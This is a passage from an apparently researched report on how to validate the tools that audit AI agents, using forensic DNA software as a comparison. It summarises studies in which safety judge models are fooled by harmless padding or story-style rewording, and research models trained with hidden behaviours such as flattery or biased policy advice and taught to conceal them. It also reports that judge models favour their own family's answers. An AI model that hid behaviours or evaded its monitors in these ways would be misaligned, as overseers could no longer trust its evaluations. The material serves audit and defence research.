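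Kalafut and colleagues also oppose rerunning real cases with different settings, because the analyst gets several ratios, can't tell which is best, and may be tempted to pick a convenient one. They borrow an analogy about two weather forecasters. If the two disagree about tomorrow, we learn only that forecasts can differ. The forecasters' records over the last 1,000 days would be much more useful.

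They are right that a disagreement doesn't show which program is better. But a court that saw only the figure of 24 would not have known that a lower threshold could raise it into the millions. Still, both sides think such questions should be settled by tests on samples whose contributors are known.

An assessor would probably have found nothing wrong with the STRmix analysis. Kalafut and colleagues say that the laboratory had validated its threshold, and that analysts may depart from standard procedure only for specific, documented reasons. The analyst followed the rules and reached a figure that depended heavily on the choice of threshold, which the laboratory had made long before anyone saw the package.

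### Faults in shared code

Thompson's comparison concerned programs that were working as designed. In December 2014, analysts at Queensland Health in Australia found a coding fault in STRmix. According to STRmix (2016), the fault could affect mixtures of three or four people when one contributor was already known and the analyst had assumed more contributors than the visible peaks required. It typically changed the ratio about tenfold, in either direction. The developers released a corrected version within a week.

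A newspaper reported the fault in March 2015, and lawyers have argued about its importance ever since. STRmix (2021) says Queensland amended 24 witness statements, all before the cases reached court, and that the fault affected only some of the 60 cases that critics mention. In some of the 24, the reported figure didn't change, because Australian laboratories report nothing higher than 100 billion.

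When laboratories elsewhere rechecked their work, South Australia found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000, and New Zealand found seven profiles worth a further look among about 3,700. Together, that is roughly one in 1,000. A laboratory that tried the program on 100 similar samples before adopting it would have had about a 10 per cent chance of encountering the fault at least once. It would then have had to notice that a ratio was ten times too high or too low, without knowing what the ratio should be. In STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, the developers acknowledge that they thought the circumstances that cause the fault were unlikely and had not specifically tested them.

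This history partly supports the note about general use. Users found five of the first 14 faults discovered after release, and the developers found the other nine. A program with many competent users does get better, but these users were producing evidence for courts while the program still had the faults.

A later fault shows why each version needs its own checks. In very long calculations, STRmix could exceed the largest number it could store. The developers corrected this in version 2.3, but accidentally reintroduced the fault from version 2.4 onwards while making the code more efficient. The problem was rare and usually produced an error message, but it could make a person who had contributed DNA look excluded. A laboratory that relied on years of good experience with version 2.3 would have missed it.

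### Would it help to read the code?

Prosecutors in a New Jersey murder case used TrueAllele to link the defendant, Corey Pickett, to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers wanted to check the program for faults, but the trial judge refused them access to the source code, which the company treats as a trade secret. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision and ordered access under a protective order that would bar the reviewers from passing the code to competitors.

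Before a defendant can get the code, the judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The court noted that nobody independent had ever evaluated whether TrueAllele's code correctly carried out its methods, and it refused to let the defence or the judge simply accept the company's word.

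The court cited three examples to show the value of reading code. Reviewers had found significant errors in a breathalyser. In 2017 a review showed that FST, a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner, did not work as intended. The court also wrote that analysts found errors in STRmix after its developers had to reveal the code. STRmix's developers dispute the last example. They say outside reviewers had read the code three times and found no fault that affected performance, although some faults were present at the time. By their account, people found 11 of the 14 known faults by recalculating intermediate results separately, and the other three by investigating odd results that appeared in use.

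STRmix has an interest in this argument, but its account is specific and is quite strong evidence against the idea that reading code is enough. Reading code is also slow. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, according to the Associated Press (2021), and Perlin testified that a few dozen lines could take a person hours. At two hours for 40 lines, one reviewer would need more than four years of full-time work to read it all. In practice a reviewer would concentrate on the critical parts, and would learn more by running the program as well.

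FST shows why a defendant might want to look anyway. The medical examiner's office had validated the program internally, and two New York bodies had approved it. But according to Midpage's summary of a later New Jersey case, *State v. Rochat*, the court held that prosecutors had not shown the program to be generally accepted, and reversed the defendant's convictions. Courts still allow evidence from some software of this kind. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), a New Jersey judge refused to exclude evidence from two versions of STRmix.

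An outside reviewer of an AI testing tool would learn little from a judge model's code about how it will label a reply, because that depends on billions of numbers the model learned in training. The vendor's instructions to the judge are much easier to review. They may fit on a page, so an auditor could read them in ten minutes and see whether a promised refund counts as a failure.

### The American review of DNA software

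The most thorough public examination of these programs comes from NIST, the US standards agency. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) wanted to judge from public evidence how reliable the methods are. They drew on 72 published articles, validation summaries from 20 laboratories, 20 studies that compared laboratories, and more than ten years of proficiency tests. They published a draft in 2021 and the final version in December 2024.

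NIST found that the published validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to assess reliability. Several laboratories answered that outsiders had already reviewed their studies during accreditation, and invited NIST to look at the studies privately. NIST declined, saying that a private review would only require the public to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

The final version also no longer includes an overall verdict, partly because no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. With samples of known origin, researchers can check whether a program supports the right conclusion, but not whether the ratio should have been 10,000 or 100,000. They can still test the ratios as a group, for example by checking that the program very rarely gives a ratio of 1,000 or more for someone who did not contribute to the sample. Butler and colleagues still regard this kind of software as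 the best available for mixtures, provided that a laboratory has validated it on known samples as complex as those in its cases.

They report that, under the FBI's quality standards for DNA laboratories, auditors check that validation by answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the laboratory has done accuracy studies and mixture studies. The audit has no way to assess how reliably the method performs. If the method supported the wrong person in 1 test in 10,000 in one laboratory's study, and in 1 test in 100 in another's, both laboratories would get a "yes" because both had done the study.

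Proficiency tests have a different weakness. They mostly use DNA from one person, or simple mixtures with plenty of DNA from each of two people. Real cases often involve more people and much less DNA, and those are the cases in which laboratories disagree. A laboratory could pass every test for ten years without analyzing a sample like the one from the drug package.

Butler and colleagues also cite a study by Columbia University researchers of how people in the field talk about the software. People sometimes described the program as merely the analyst's tool and sometimes as what settled the matter. The study's title, "Is your accuser me, or is it the software?", comes from this confusion.

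### Examiners and the top of the list

An experiment with fingerprint examiners measured how software can influence the person who makes the final decision. A fingerprint system compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. The examiner then compares each candidate with the print and decides whether any of them match, and the ranking formally has no part in that decision.

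In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for 55,200 comparisons in all. They varied the position of the matching print, which affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong person, they tended to choose someone near the top of the list, even if the correct match was further down.

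The examiners were doing their ordinary work, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from students in a laboratory. Following the ranking can be reasonable, because a good system usually puts the best candidate first and an examiner with 50 lists to get through has to spend time where it is most likely to be useful. But the examiner's signature is supposed to mean that the examiner made an independent comparison, and the experiment suggests that the comparison is not fully independent.

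An auditor could easily fall into the same habit. If a tool sorts the refund agent's replies from most to least suspicious, the auditor may read the first 30 carefully and skim the next 70. An assessor watching the auditor would be unlikely to notice the problem, because each comparison would look competent. Dror and colleagues could see it only because they knew where the right answers were. The auditor could guard against the habit by reading the replies in random order with the scores hidden.

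### Accreditation for AI testers

The 2026 programmes from Singapore and CREST accredit firms that test AI but not the tools those firms use, so an accredited firm can use a vendor's tool that has not been accredited.

A laboratory might also seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 itself. NATA, the Australian accreditation body, already applies the standard to laboratories that test software, and its *Software and information system performance testing* (2018) explains how. The document predates today's AI agents, so assessors would have to decide what counts as adequate validation of a judge model.

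Some new guidance covers a closely related matter, the use of AI by accredited organisations in their own work, which includes a laboratory's use of a judge model to score replies. In a March bulletin, UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, says that the uses of AI are too varied for a single set of requirements to suit every organisation, and warns that a system that goes on learning may need continuous validation. In *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), UKAS promises case studies over the following year. Until those appear, much will depend on whether the assessor knows what to ask.

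### When every laboratory has the same tool

Proficiency testing could make up for some of this, because it looks at results instead of paperwork. Organisers commonly score each laboratory with

*z* = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation,

where the assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation is the expected spread between competent laboratories. A score above 3 or below −3 usually means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

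Suppose 20 accredited laboratories test the same refund agent, which really fails 5 per cent of the time. Eighteen of them use the same tool properly. It catches 40 per cent of failures and raises no false alarms, so they report about 2 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points. The nineteenth also uses the tool but accidentally tests the agent without its safety instructions, and reports 12 per cent. The last has people read every transcript and reports 5 per cent.

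Organisers often take the assigned value from the participants' results, which would make it about 2 per cent here. Eighteen laboratories then pass, and the careless one rightly gets a score of about 22. But the laboratory that read the transcripts gets (5 − 2) / 0.45, or about 6.7, so it also has to explain its result.

Accreditation is good at exposing careless laboratories. Assessors would catch one that lost its records, let untrained staff run tests or installed an update without checking it, all of which are fairly common causes of wrong results. But if all the laboratories in a proficiency test had bought the same faulty tool from the same vendor, their results would agree and the organiser would not notice the fault.

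The same caution applies to the evidence for STRmix. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of methods, reports that the program performed consistently on 2,825 mixtures at 31 laboratories. That is good evidence that laboratories can use STRmix properly, but any mistake in its code could have affected all 31. The review also reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, a separate program with public code, generally gave ratios within tenfold of each other on mixtures. Two programs written by different teams are much less likely to share a mistake than copies of the same program, so this smaller comparison is better evidence that the code is correct.

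An organiser of AI proficiency tests could do better by sending laboratories an agent with planted defects, so that the assigned value doesn't depend on the participants' results. It could also ask each laboratory to name its tool and version, and compare results by tool. In the example, this comparison would quickly lead someone to ask why every laboratory using the same product had missed the same failures.

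A laboratory can also rely on another laboratory's investigation of the product. In a technical report on laboratories that test information technology, ISO/IEC (1995) provided for "validation laboratories", which test the tools that other laboratories use in their own testing. An accredited laboratory of this kind could measure a judge model's error rates once, for a particular version and use, and every auditor who bought the tool could read the report.

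## How accurate are the tools that test AI systems?

Researchers have begun measuring how often judge models and other AI testing tools are wrong, as a validation laboratory would. They have mostly studied free, public tools, which anyone can run without a vendor's permission. An auditor can't assume a closed commercial product has the same error rates, but can ask its vendor about the same kinds of error.

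### Misses and false alarms

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four public judge models, which label an AI system's answers as harmful or safe. They used 100 answers, half of which most of the three human raters had labelled harmful. They then had another language model rewrite the answers in different styles, including as a story, and tested the judges again.

| Judge model | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed when told as a story |
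|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |

WildGuard labelled 93 per cent of the original answers correctly. It missed only one of the 50 harmful answers, or 2 per cent, but with so small a sample the true miss rate could be as high as about 11 per cent. Its false alarms would be a bigger problem in an audit. If the refund agent fails in 50 of 1,000 conversations, a judge with WildGuard's error rates would catch 49 of the failures and wrongly flag 114 of the 950 acceptable conversations. The measured failure rate would be 16.3 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent.

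The rewriting hardly changed what the answers meant: a person who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99 per cent of the time. Yet the HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A developer that gave its agent a more literary style could therefore lower the agent's measured failure rate without meaning to deceive anyone.

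Deliberate deception worked even better. When Eiras and colleagues surrounded the harmful answers with harmless text, WildGuard missed every one. A judge's low miss rate on ordinary replies is therefore poor evidence of how well it detects replies designed to evade it.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) ran five attack methods against four AI models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automated judges, including HarmBench and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench judge, for example, correctly classified 45 per cent of one model's replies to undisguised harmful requests and 58 per cent of another's.

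These error rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because people labelled only replies that a different judge had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals, which are easy to label. But a tool that sends suspicious replies to a second judge gives that judge the same sort of difficult cases.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Some attack methods try a request thousands of times and count a success if the judge flags any of the replies. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, then 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false success against an agent that never fails. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. They suggest collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

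They also found that a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When three judges mislabelled a reply, the fourth usually did too. Agreement between judges can therefore mislead an auditor even when the judges are different models.

### Small changes to the instructions

A vendor can change a judge's verdicts by changing its instructions, even if the judge model stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge scored six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, the measured rate of harmful replies from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent.

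Most of that range came from wording. Two versions had the same structure and asked for the same analysis, but one addressed the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other as a "seasoned content safety specialist", with similar small differences elsewhere. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3 per cent with the first version and 33.3 per cent with the second, so under a 15 per cent limit, it would have passed only with the first.

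GPT-4.1's rate varied less, staying between 3.2 and 5.2 per cent under all 12 versions. Wording mattered most for requests involving copyright, where reasonable people might disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful. It made no difference for requests involving harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't identify the most accurate version. But it gives auditors a reason to ask for a record of changes to the judge's instructions as well as to the test cases.

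### Judges that keep to their own standard

A judge model's instructions usually include a policy on what counts as a failure. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 judge models follow such a policy when it differs from what they learned in training. One altered policy classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm.

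On requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15 per cent of their verdicts under the altered policies, but they changed only about 5 per cent. They were just as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they hardly used it. Alloula and colleagues conclude that people who write their own policy may end up applying "the policy of one of the frontier labs".

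The judges seem to have understood the altered policies. When the researchers removed every reference to safety and asked for the labels "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges made more than twice as many of the changes. Most also did well with an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe. The judges had trouble mainly when a policy contradicted their safety training.

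A retailer's refund rules are probably closer to the ball sports, since a model is unlikely to have been trained towards a particular answer on whether a shop should accept returns after 45 days. An auditor has more reason to worry about, say, a counselling service whose agent has to discuss self-harm. The auditor may believe the vendor's judge is applying the service's policy when it is largely applying standards set by the company that trained the judge. The auditor would then be relying on a company that has no part in the audit and may not know about it.

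### When the judge and the agent are related

The model that judges the answers sometimes comes from the same company as the model under test. A vendor might, for example, use a GPT model to judge a refund agent built on another GPT model. Several studies have found that judge models favour their own answers or those of related models.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

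self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. For example, if a model ranked its own answer second and the other judges ranked it fourth on average, its self-preference was two places. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names does not remove it.

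This calculation compares different judges' opinions of the same answer because a model that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how misleading a cruder comparison can be. They asked judges from four families of older open models to choose between pairs of answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were better. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, all four families got extra support from their own judge, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

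Familiarity may explain part of this. Related models write alike, and judges tended to favour text they could easily predict. Allowing for predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61 per cent, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect. A more basic weakness was that the judges picked a different winner in 55.4 per cent of comparisons when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers.

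The size of the bias isn't settled. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, but finds no family bias in Llama or Mistral models. These studies concern judgments of answer quality, but an auditor usually needs a pass or a fail. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and others that found self-preference even when judges answered yes-or-no questions from a fixed list, so strict criteria may not remove it.

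Even a modest bias in the judge could change whether a system is certified. For example, two refund agents might each fail in 35 of 1,000 conversations, one built on a model related to the judge and the other on an unrelated model. Suppose the judge catches 70 per cent of the related agent's failures and 80 per cent of the unrelated agent's, and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of acceptable replies from either. The measured failure rates would be about 2.9 per cent for the related agent and 3.3 per cent for the unrelated one, so only the related agent would pass a 3 per cent limit.

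If the developer of the agent also supplies the judge, the two models may have learned the same standard of acceptable behaviour. For example, the judge might not flag an agent for revealing a customer's town because both models learned to treat that as acceptable. The developer could also adjust the judge to be lenient, and would have a commercial reason to do so. An auditor can reduce these risks by using a judge from another company.

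### What the test set measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Even perfect scoring is of little use if the tasks don't measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a benchmark measures something abstract, such as reasoning or safety.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. A language model and then human reviewers removed papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts answered a standard set of questions about each remaining paper.

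A review of AI benchmark papers found that 78.2 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell a real difference from chance. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

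The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out commercial vendors' private test sets. These might be better than the published ones, which conference reviewers have at least read.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, to explain construct validity. Its creators wanted to study models' reasoning, but solving the problems also requires understanding the text and doing arithmetic. A model that reasons correctly but multiplies badly will get the wrong answer, which is why the creators gave their own model a calculator. A model may also remember solutions from its training. When other researchers tested models on similar new problems, scores fell significantly, which suggests that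 this had happened. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want researchers to be more careful when using it to test logical reasoning.

A vendor's test of whether an AI agent can be manipulated into paying improper refunds can mislead in two ways. The agent might fail because it miscalculated whether the 30-day refund window had passed, not because a customer fooled it. A tester could check for this by first asking the agent about the same purchase without any trickery. The agent might also pass because its developer trained it on a published list of tricks. If the vendor calls its score "resistance to manipulation" without checking either possibility, the auditor shouldn't repeat the phrase in a report.

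### Several tools, one system

Tools that measure the same thing should give broadly similar results. Psychologists call this convergent validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four free security scanners on the same four models. A scanner sends a model hostile prompts and scores the replies. The table shows the share of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) that each scanner counted as successful.

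| Model tested | Garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |

Each scanner used its own prompts, so a higher figure may only mean that its prompts were harder to resist. But the scanners also ranked the models differently. Command R was the easiest model to jailbreak in three scanners' results and the second hardest in PyRIT's. For a company choosing between Command R and Mistral Small, PyRIT's results would have favored Command R, while the other three scanners' results would have favored Mistral Small.

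Some of the disagreement came from bad scoring. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found that Garak's scorers misjudged whether an attack had succeeded in up to 37 per cent of cases. A scorer in another scanner treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had just said it was willing to produce unethical content. The developers have updated these tools since 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the current versions.

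Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, isolated the effect of scoring in a newer version of Garak. They kept the attacks and the models' replies the same and replaced Garak's scorers, most of which look for particular words or patterns, with a judge model. The two scoring methods gave different results for more than 5 per cent of the replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and for more than half in six of those categories.

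To find out which was right, the researchers used another language model as a referee. Across the 22 categories, its verdicts matched those of Garak's scorers 72 per cent of the time and those of the judge model 89 per cent. The referee could also be wrong, but one of the researchers labelled 200 replies and agreed with it on 93 per cent, which is encouraging but rests on one person's opinion. Garak's simple scorers did better than the judge model in four categories, so newer methods aren't always an improvement.

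Scoring can be made more accurate at little cost. Replacing only the worst few scorers raised accuracy from 72 to about 82 per cent and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them raised accuracy to 89 per cent and added $5.25. An auditor using a free scanner could make and document such changes, but one using a closed product would have to persuade the vendor to make them.

A single tool can also give different results when it repeats the same test. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same deliberately vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 per cent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56 per cent. An auditor who ran GPT-4o-mini once would therefore have a 44 per cent chance of not seeing the full weakness. Five runs would reduce that chance to less than 2 per cent, if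 the runs are independent.

Running the same model repeatedly can still miss weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded more often than GPT-4o-mini, but it never tried a stolen password on a second service, so running it 100 times would be unlikely to reveal a weakness that depends on doing so. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so using both models would be better than using either alone.

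The security comparisons use free tools, but an auditor choosing between two commercial products needs the same experiment run on those products. Testers would send both products' prompts to one unchanged agent, score all the replies with both products' judges, and have people label the replies on which the judges differ. This would show whether the products disagree because of their prompts or their scoring, which the four-scanner table can't show.

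### Accuracy claims that a regulator questioned

Vendors sometimes advertise an accuracy figure, and in the United States they need evidence for it. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against Workado, a company selling a tool that detects AI-written text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed the tool was more than 98 per cent accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content. Tossing a coin would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

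The FTC also alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had also trained the model on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The final order bars Workado from advertising its detectors' accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence." The company settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The FTC brought a related case in 2025 against accessiBe, which had advertised that its automated tool could make any website comply with international accessibility guidelines. The company agreed to pay $1 million. Its promise was more like an AI testing tool's verdict than Workado's was, because customers were buying assurance that they met a standard.

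Both cases depended on what the companies had advertised. A vendor that claims its judge model is 98 per cent accurate now has good reason to keep the evidence, and an auditor can ask to see it. If a vendor publishes no error rate, the regulator has no accuracy claim to challenge, so auditors may have to demand the figure in their contracts, along with a description of the replies used to measure it.

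### An AI developer buys a testing company

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes software for attacking and evaluating AI applications. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and keep developing Promptfoo's open-source project. Promptfoo told customers that service and support would continue.

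This has advantages for users. Promptfoo expects more resources and access to research on the models, which could help it find weaknesses that outsiders would miss. Developers who test their agents while building them will also fix more faults than those who wait for an audit.

An auditor has different needs. If the refund agent runs on Frontier and the auditor tests it with Promptfoo, OpenAI supplies both the product and the tool that tests it. Continued service lets the auditor keep using Promptfoo, but OpenAI would still control which attacks come with it and how it scores replies by default. Even without meaning to weaken the tests, OpenAI might prioritize attacks that its own models already resist, because its researchers have studied those most.

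The open-source code provides some protection. An auditor can keep a copy of one version, compare it with later ones, add attacks from elsewhere and choose a judge from a different company. Anyone who dislikes OpenAI's direction can also publish a modified version. Features available only in Frontier would be harder to check.

Security companies have also been buying testing companies. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI, and F5 acquired CalypsoAI. Their conflict of interest is the opposite, because a company that sells protection for AI systems may benefit when its tests find many failures. An auditor who knows who owns a tool can at least guess which errors to look for first: missed failures if the owner built the agent, and false alarms if the owner sells protection.

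## How can an audit tool's own validity be verified?

Knowing who owns a tool helps an auditor guess which errors it makes, but someone still has to count them. The usual method is to have people carefully label a set of replies and compare their labels with the tool's. People make mistakes too, so someone should check their labels, and that check should itself be verified.

The sociologist Harry Collins called a version of this problem the experimenter's regress. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors and found none. Physicists needed a good detector to learn whether the waves were there, but they couldn't judge a detector by its results without already knowing the answer. They tested the detectors with artificial pulses of known strength. The critics' detectors picked up the pulses better than Weber's, but Weber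 replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins concluded that such a test always assumes the artificial signal is similar enough to the real one. The philosopher Allan Franklin answered that the physicists could still settle the question, and that most of them had good reasons for siding with Weber's critics.

An AI testing tool is easier to check than Weber's detector, because a person can read a transcript and see whether the agent agreed to an improper refund. But a few mistakes in the reference labels can greatly distort the tool's measured accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are failures, and a judge model labels all 1,000 correctly. Human reviewers label the same replies, but they miss five of the failures and wrongly mark ten acceptable replies as failures. They count 55 failures, of which the judge flagged 45, so they report its sensitivity as 82 per cent when it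 is actually 100 per cent.

### How measurement science limits the regress

Laboratories that measure weight have the same problem and manage it well. A shop checks its scale against a metal weight, which a laboratory has checked against a more accurate one, and the chain continues up to the agreed definition of the kilogram. Each check has a stated uncertainty, so the shop knows that its scale is right to within, say, two grams.

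At the top of the calibration chain, laboratories compare methods that work differently. Before the kilogram was redefined in 2019, some laboratories measured the Planck constant, on which the new definition is based, by balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force, and others by counting the atoms in a silicon sphere. Few faults could have affected both methods in the same way, so their agreement was strong evidence that the measurements were accurate.

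AI testing has nothing as well established, but the same habits help. In the example above, the judge and the first readers disagree about only 15 replies. Fresh readers could review those in little more than an hour, and might find that the judge was right every time. This would miss any mistakes that the judge and the first readers shared, which is a reason to use readers and judges that work as differently as possible.

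An auditor can also use the stated uncertainty to decide when to stop checking. If the checks so far put the refund agent's true failure rate between 1.0 and 2.3 per cent, and the limit is 3 per cent, more checking is unlikely to change the decision.

### Planting defects and counting the finds

A tester can avoid much of the argument over labels by creating the faults. For example, the tester builds 118 refund agents and gives 59 of them one fault each. One agent pays anybody who claims to be a lawyer, and another reveals a customer's address at the third request. The tester confirms each fault by triggering it, then gives all 118 agents to the tool's operator without revealing which are faulty. From the results, the tester can calculate the tool's sensitivity and specificity per agent instead of per reply.

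Physicists tested themselves in this way in 2010, when a small team secretly added a false signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors. The other scientists found the signal and drafted a paper about it before the team told them it was false. This tested the scientists and their methods of analysis as well as the detectors. A test of an audit tool can also test the auditor and the auditor's methods if the auditor operates the tool.

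If a tool misses a share *m* of defects, then

chance of finding all *n* planted defects = (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

A tool that misses 5 per cent of defects has a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or about 4.8 per cent, of finding all 59 defects in a test. A perfect score on 59 defects therefore supports the claim that the tool misses fewer than 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a limit of 10 per cent requires a perfect score on 29 defects, and supporting a limit of 1 per cent requires a perfect score on 299. If the tool misses one defect, the tester needs 93 defects rather than 59 to support the 5 per cent limit.

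The claim covers only faults of the kind the tester planted. If all 59 agents give in to strangers who claim to be administrators, a perfect score is no evidence that the tool would catch agents that give in to patient, plausible liars. If the 59 faults are rewordings of one trick, the tester learns little more than a single fault would have shown. This is Weber's objection again, and the tester can only weaken it by planting many different kinds of fault, including some from real incidents.

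*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the kind of defect matters. The researchers built and publicly released 56 language models with planted defects. These were 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, by training it either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. The resulting models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a milder or a stricter method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

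An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right.

| Extra tool | How it works | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
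| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The agent's tool chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads conversations that an automated auditor has already held with the model | 30.9% |
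| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering made the investigating agent worse, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own. With Petri, the number of runs in which they found the model that defers to mistaken users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, but the number in which they found the model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. So a tool can produce useful evidence and still make the person or agent using it less thorough.

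Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. A vendor of the text-completion tool could truthfully advertise an 86.6 per cent success rate by testing it only on the easiest group.

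The researchers warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. A stronger investigator might also use the tools better than Haiku 4.5 did. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent had ten guesses, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report a problem in a sound model. Although the agent made 896 runs with each tool, the models had only 14 behaviours between them, so the runs are weaker evidence about how well the tools would work on other behaviours.

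Building the reference systems takes the most time. If an engineer needs four hours to plant and confirm each fault, 59 faults take 236 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. The tester can then run every vendor's tool on the same systems. If a tool flags a sound agent, someone also has to find out whether the tool is wrong or the agent has a fault that nobody planted.

### In aviation, more reliance requires more evidence

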